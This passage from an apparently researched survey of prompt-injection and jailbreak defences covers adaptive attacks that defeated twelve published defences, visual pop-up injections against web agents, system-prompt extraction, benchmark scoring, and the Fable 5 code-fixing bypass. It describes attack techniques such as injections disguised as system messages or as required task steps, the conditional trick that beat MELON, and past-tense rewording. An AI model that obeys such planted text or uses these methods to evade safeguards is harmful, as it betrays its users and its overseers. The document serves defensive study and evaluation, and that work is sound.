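The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap was bigger than two tasks. This suggests that more attacks don't reliably make a better defence, though it is only weak evidence that they make a worse one. Training helped Qwen3-4B overall. Zorz notes that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained version on them.

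He and colleagues think the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for using the trick again in new words. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward of

$$r = s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the techniques already found explain the new attack. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing.

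Persistent attackers still succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, after around 250 tries at each. The agents stayed useful, with Qwen3-4B completing 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. The earlier methods could make agents much less useful. Llama-8B went from completing 40.21% of ordinary tasks to 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent can learn to stop working whenever its data looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished.

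### Keeping the planner away from the data

Defences outside the model can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks under attack. The agent completed 60.9% of users' tasks without a defence, 32.0% with a detector that screened incoming data for injections, and 69.9% when the user's request was simply repeated. Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark, because some injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay.

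Anwar and colleagues describe a proposal by Willison that divides the work between two models and does not depend on recognising injections. A "planner" receives the user's instructions but never reads outside data. A "quarantined" model reads the data and stores its results in named variables, which the planner can pass on but not read.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a manager. The planner receives only this request. Its plan has the quarantined model summarise the mail and store the result as `summary`, then has the software send `summary` to the manager's address. The quarantined model reads the outsider's email, including the instruction to forward ten invoices. That instruction may well change the model's output, but the model can only write text into the variable. The planner never receives the instruction, so no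 step in its plan forwards the invoices.

The design protects the choice of actions, but the outsider can still manipulate the content those actions use, including the summary. The planted text might make the quarantined model report that a supplier has new bank details, and the manager might then pay the wrong account.

Some requests also let data determine the target of an action. If the employee says "send the invoices to the address in this email", the planner has to pass along an address that it cannot inspect and that the outsider may have written. The company could have its software record where each value came from, and ask the employee to confirm before it sends company files to any address taken from an outside message. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it holds however persuasive the email is. But the rule also interrupts legitimate work, and an employee who gets many confirmation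 requests may start approving them without looking.

Tasks that depend on what the data says are harder still, because the planner can't prepare steps for "deal with whatever this customer needs" without learning what the customer needs. Anwar and colleagues left open how effective the design would be and how much it would reduce performance. For question 120, the design suggests that engineers can secure some actions even when the model is easily fooled, provided that the plan doesn't depend on what the outsider wrote.

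### Leaks of the system prompt

Ordinary code can also check the application's output, which is one answer to question 123, on leaks of system prompts. A user can often extract the prompt just by asking the model to repeat its instructions. The leak may expose a company's work or, if the developer put passwords in the prompt, give the user access to other systems. Anwar and colleagues suggested filtering the output for excerpts from the prompt, but warned that such filters are typically brittle.

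The study by Deep and colleagues seems to contradict them. The team, mostly from Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, put three secrets in a system prompt and had an attacker model refine its requests for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Every protection that relied on the model failed. A prompt that declared its instructions the highest priority failed in round 247, and one that repeated the security rules at the end failed in round 277. Two setups with an output filter had no recorded leaks in what the team counts as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

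The difference comes from what counted as a leak. The filter blocked replies that contained exact text from the system prompt, and the scoring program also looked for exact text. A reply that paraphrased the instructions or spelled out a password letter by letter would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding or rewording can evade both the filter and the scoring program. The result therefore confirms that a filter can reliably block verbatim copies, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't refute the warning about brittleness.

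Their more useful advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt. If a separate service holds the password and the model can only send it requests, no wording will extract the password from the model. The instructions have to stay in the prompt, so developers should write them assuming that users may eventually read them.

### Agents that read the screen

Web agents are hard to protect by separating plans from data, because they have to look at a page to decide where to click. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this case by placing pop-ups over copies of ten real websites. A pop-up might show a message that the session had expired, with a button to sign in again. Nothing visible was suspicious, but the button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a file download controlled by the attacker.

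The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One type saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. With no defence, the original pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs with the screenshot agent and 89.3% with the other. Zhang and colleagues then added ten or eleven defences, one at a time, and let an attacker model revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both types of agent, so on average the defences achieved almost nothing. A few did better, but the best still let through 69.8% of attacks on the screenshot agent and 74.1% on the other.

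These pop-ups also show a limit of privilege levels. A model trained to ignore orders in web pages still has to follow ordinary page features, such as sign-in prompts, or it can't use the web. It therefore has to judge whether each prompt is genuine, and a screenshot doesn't show the address a button leads to.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack in the test, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The test also used the original attack pop-ups, which had not been adapted to the new detector.

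## Why did defences that looked strong fail when attackers adapted?

The retrained pop-up detector had a perfect score against attacks that nobody had tailored to it. Such a score depends on which attacks researchers try and what they count as a success, and papers in 2024 differed on both.

### What counts as a success

Question 115 asks for a standard test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate as

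$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the forbidden task, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the attack prompts, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens. The judge $c$ gives 1 if the reply carries out the task and 0 if it doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Some papers used a program that searched for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. With that kind of judge, changing $T$ alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%.

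For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fixed $T$ at 512, wrote 510 harmful tasks and trained a classifier as the judge. They also tested judges on awkward cases, such as replies that refuse and then comply, or harmful replies to some other request, and many judges from earlier papers failed. They compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked everywhere, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that size alone won't solve the problem.

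A reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the replies were vague or incoherent, and a supposed set of bomb instructions contained nothing usable. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions and uses a language model to grade each answer:

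$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{s+v}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $v$ rate from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing the answer is.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several automated judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge that searched for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average and tended to rank more effective jailbreaks below less effective ones. The StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges each scored replies only about 0.01 too high on average and ranked the jailbreaks much as people did. The older judges were so far off partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so it agrees to help and then helps badly.

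A third benchmark from 2024, JailbreakBench, which Tramèr helped to build, publishes the attack prompts so that others can rerun them.

These benchmarks made papers easier to compare, but they left some of question 115 open. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That makes answers easy to grade and safe to publish, but a high score doesn't show that a jailbreak gives access to rare expertise. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to withhold, so its overall score reflects company policy as well as robustness. A benchmark that fixes the prompts $x_i$ as well as $T$, $c$ and $y$ measures resistance only to those prompts.

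### Twelve defences under new attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

All the new attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the most promising prompts. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. One used gradients, as Zou and colleagues had done. Another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model mutate the best prompts found so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. For each defence, the team chose the automated method that looked most promising.

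| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | every case tested |
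| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data distracts a model from a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76–95% |

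Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, and MetaSecAlign had reportedly let through 2%. Prompt Sandwiching, which simply repeats the user's task, had also kept GPT-4o most useful under those attacks. It failed when attackers adapted because they presented the malicious action as a step the task required, so repeating the task gave the agent no reason to refuse.

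Attacks on the trained models often imitated messages from the system, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source by how it sounds. Many injections that passed the detectors looked like routine company procedure, so a detector could have blocked them only by also blocking more harmless text.

MELON is the clearest example of what an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action again, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags an injection. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON, the attack included a condition telling the agent to ignore the planted instruction if the task was a summary,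 and the success rate rose to 95%.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested many of them on different tasks. The attacker also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider emailing a company would not. But the people in the competition had limited feedback and still succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people because it combines the efforts of hundreds of them, but a popular product also faces many attackers.

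These results apply mainly to defences that rely on a model or a small detector to recognise an attack. The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or any system that keeps the planner away from outside data, as Willison's design does.

Question 120 is which attacks would properly test a protected system. Nasr and colleagues answer that researchers should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that failing to break it doesn't prove it is robust. They recommend that developers attack their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them too. They also checked every successful attack themselves, because an automated search can find prompts that fool the judge that scores them without achieving anything harmful.

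### Limited budgets and banned accounts

Most real attackers have far less computing power than Nasr and colleagues gave theirs, and a company that hosts a model can ban them. The researchers chose large computing budgets because they wanted to test whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver, as with encryption. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

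Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy that depends partly on bans. The company tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find. It also monitors use, keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so that it can shut attacks down quickly. This strategy could work well against someone who needs many thousands of attempts on Anthropic's own service, as attackers on its newest classifiers did.

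It does not protect open models, which anyone can run privately. It also helps less against indirect injection, because the outsider in the invoice example can practise on a private copy of a similar assistant and then send the company a single email without opening an account there.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues had warned about weak evaluations eight months before these results. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the study of the 12 defences, so the two papers are not independent. The first version, from February 2025, was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They changed the title to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the ICML conference in 2026. The new title is stronger than the paper's warning that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful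 progress".

They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are hard to define because inputs are unlimited and the idea of harm is vague, which also makes them harder to solve. Image researchers could sometimes prove that no permitted change would fool a network, but such a proof needs a limit on the attacker and a precise definition of failure.

The judges can also distort evaluations. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses. Companies update their models without announcing it, so outside researchers may be unable to repeat a result. A realistic test of prompt injections needs a working agent with tools, which is expensive to build.

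Some researchers think text should be easier to defend than images. They hope to recognise harmful behaviour in a model's internal state and stop it whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that later attacks defeated similar detectors for altered images. Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal state, also failed against adapted attacks, which supports their reply.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached a similar diagnosis and offered more detailed remedies. They propose small problems with clear answers, such as stopping a model from using slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They also propose training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so if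 an automated attack can't find one, the attack is too weak. Schwinn and colleagues also want companies to give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period.

The main argument against such exercises is that they can miss what attackers really do. Schwinn and colleagues cite a trick that people found and automated attacks had missed: rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. Guo and colleagues' tasks with PINs and formats are easy to grade but have the same drawback.

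Schwinn and colleagues also see more promise in filters than Rando and colleagues do. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a second system little to check, but a filter can inspect the meaning of a language model's reply. The Constitutional Classifiers' results support this view, although only for the attackers who tried to break them.

Researchers had used adapted attacks to break more than 50 image defences. Schwinn and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen to language model defences because the attacks cost too much. They were partly wrong, as Nasr and colleagues broke 12 within the year. But many of Nasr's team worked at leading AI companies, so poorer research groups may still be unable to do the same.

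In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (April 2025), Rando criticised researchers for competing over slightly higher success rates. Rando argued that a new role-play or encoding attack teaches little because everyone knows such attacks work. It is more useful, Rando argued, to break a defence that its developers claim is robust, for example by finding a systematic bypass of Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues achieved such a bypass later that year.

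The version on ICLR Blogposts records three disagreements. Some colleagues said that authors are poor judges of their own papers' importance, and Rando agreed and suggested asking other people early. Others said that even small advances bring people into the field. Rando largely agreed, but wanted them to work on more promising problems where possible. A third group thought that systems were becoming more robust. Rando accepted this in practice, but attributed most of the improvement to complex closed systems and noted that people had broken all of them in some way.

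### How serious was the Fable 5 jailbreak?

Two commercial models went offline in June 2026 because of a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then gave Fable 5 some code with security flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

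This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, the firm's founder, wrote it after reading Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

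The company argued that this was at most a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris denied that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard, because fixing code is ordinary defensive work. Moussouris argued that removing the model's ability to do this would only make it worse for defenders. Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. But Fable 5 refused one request and accepted another that led it to much the same flaws, so the safeguard did fail in a limited sense. It is less clear whether that failure gave anyone a dangerous new ability.

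David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the bypass serious and said that it affected the barrier between Fable 5 and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A company source gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that officials demanded the models' removal within 90 minutes without explaining the threat.

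S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique unlocked, but it comes largely from Anthropic and a reviewer the company approached.

The two sides were also measuring different things. Anthropic asked what this technique added to the tools attackers already had, while an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than a larger one in a weaker model, because a later attacker might widen it.

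The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Like the 1% attack success rate originally measured against Spotlighting, that figure measures resistance to a known attack. It doesn't show how well the classifier would stop someone who adapted the request. Anthropic also said that government testers had found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

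The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix had slowed defenders down, as predicted.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other ratings, so Amazon's finding would score 0 or close to it if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

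Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule addresses a gap in StrongREJECT, which can give full marks for information anyone could find online. Under the rule, a jailbreak's severity score can also fall when a competitor releases a stronger model, even if nobody has fixed the weakness.
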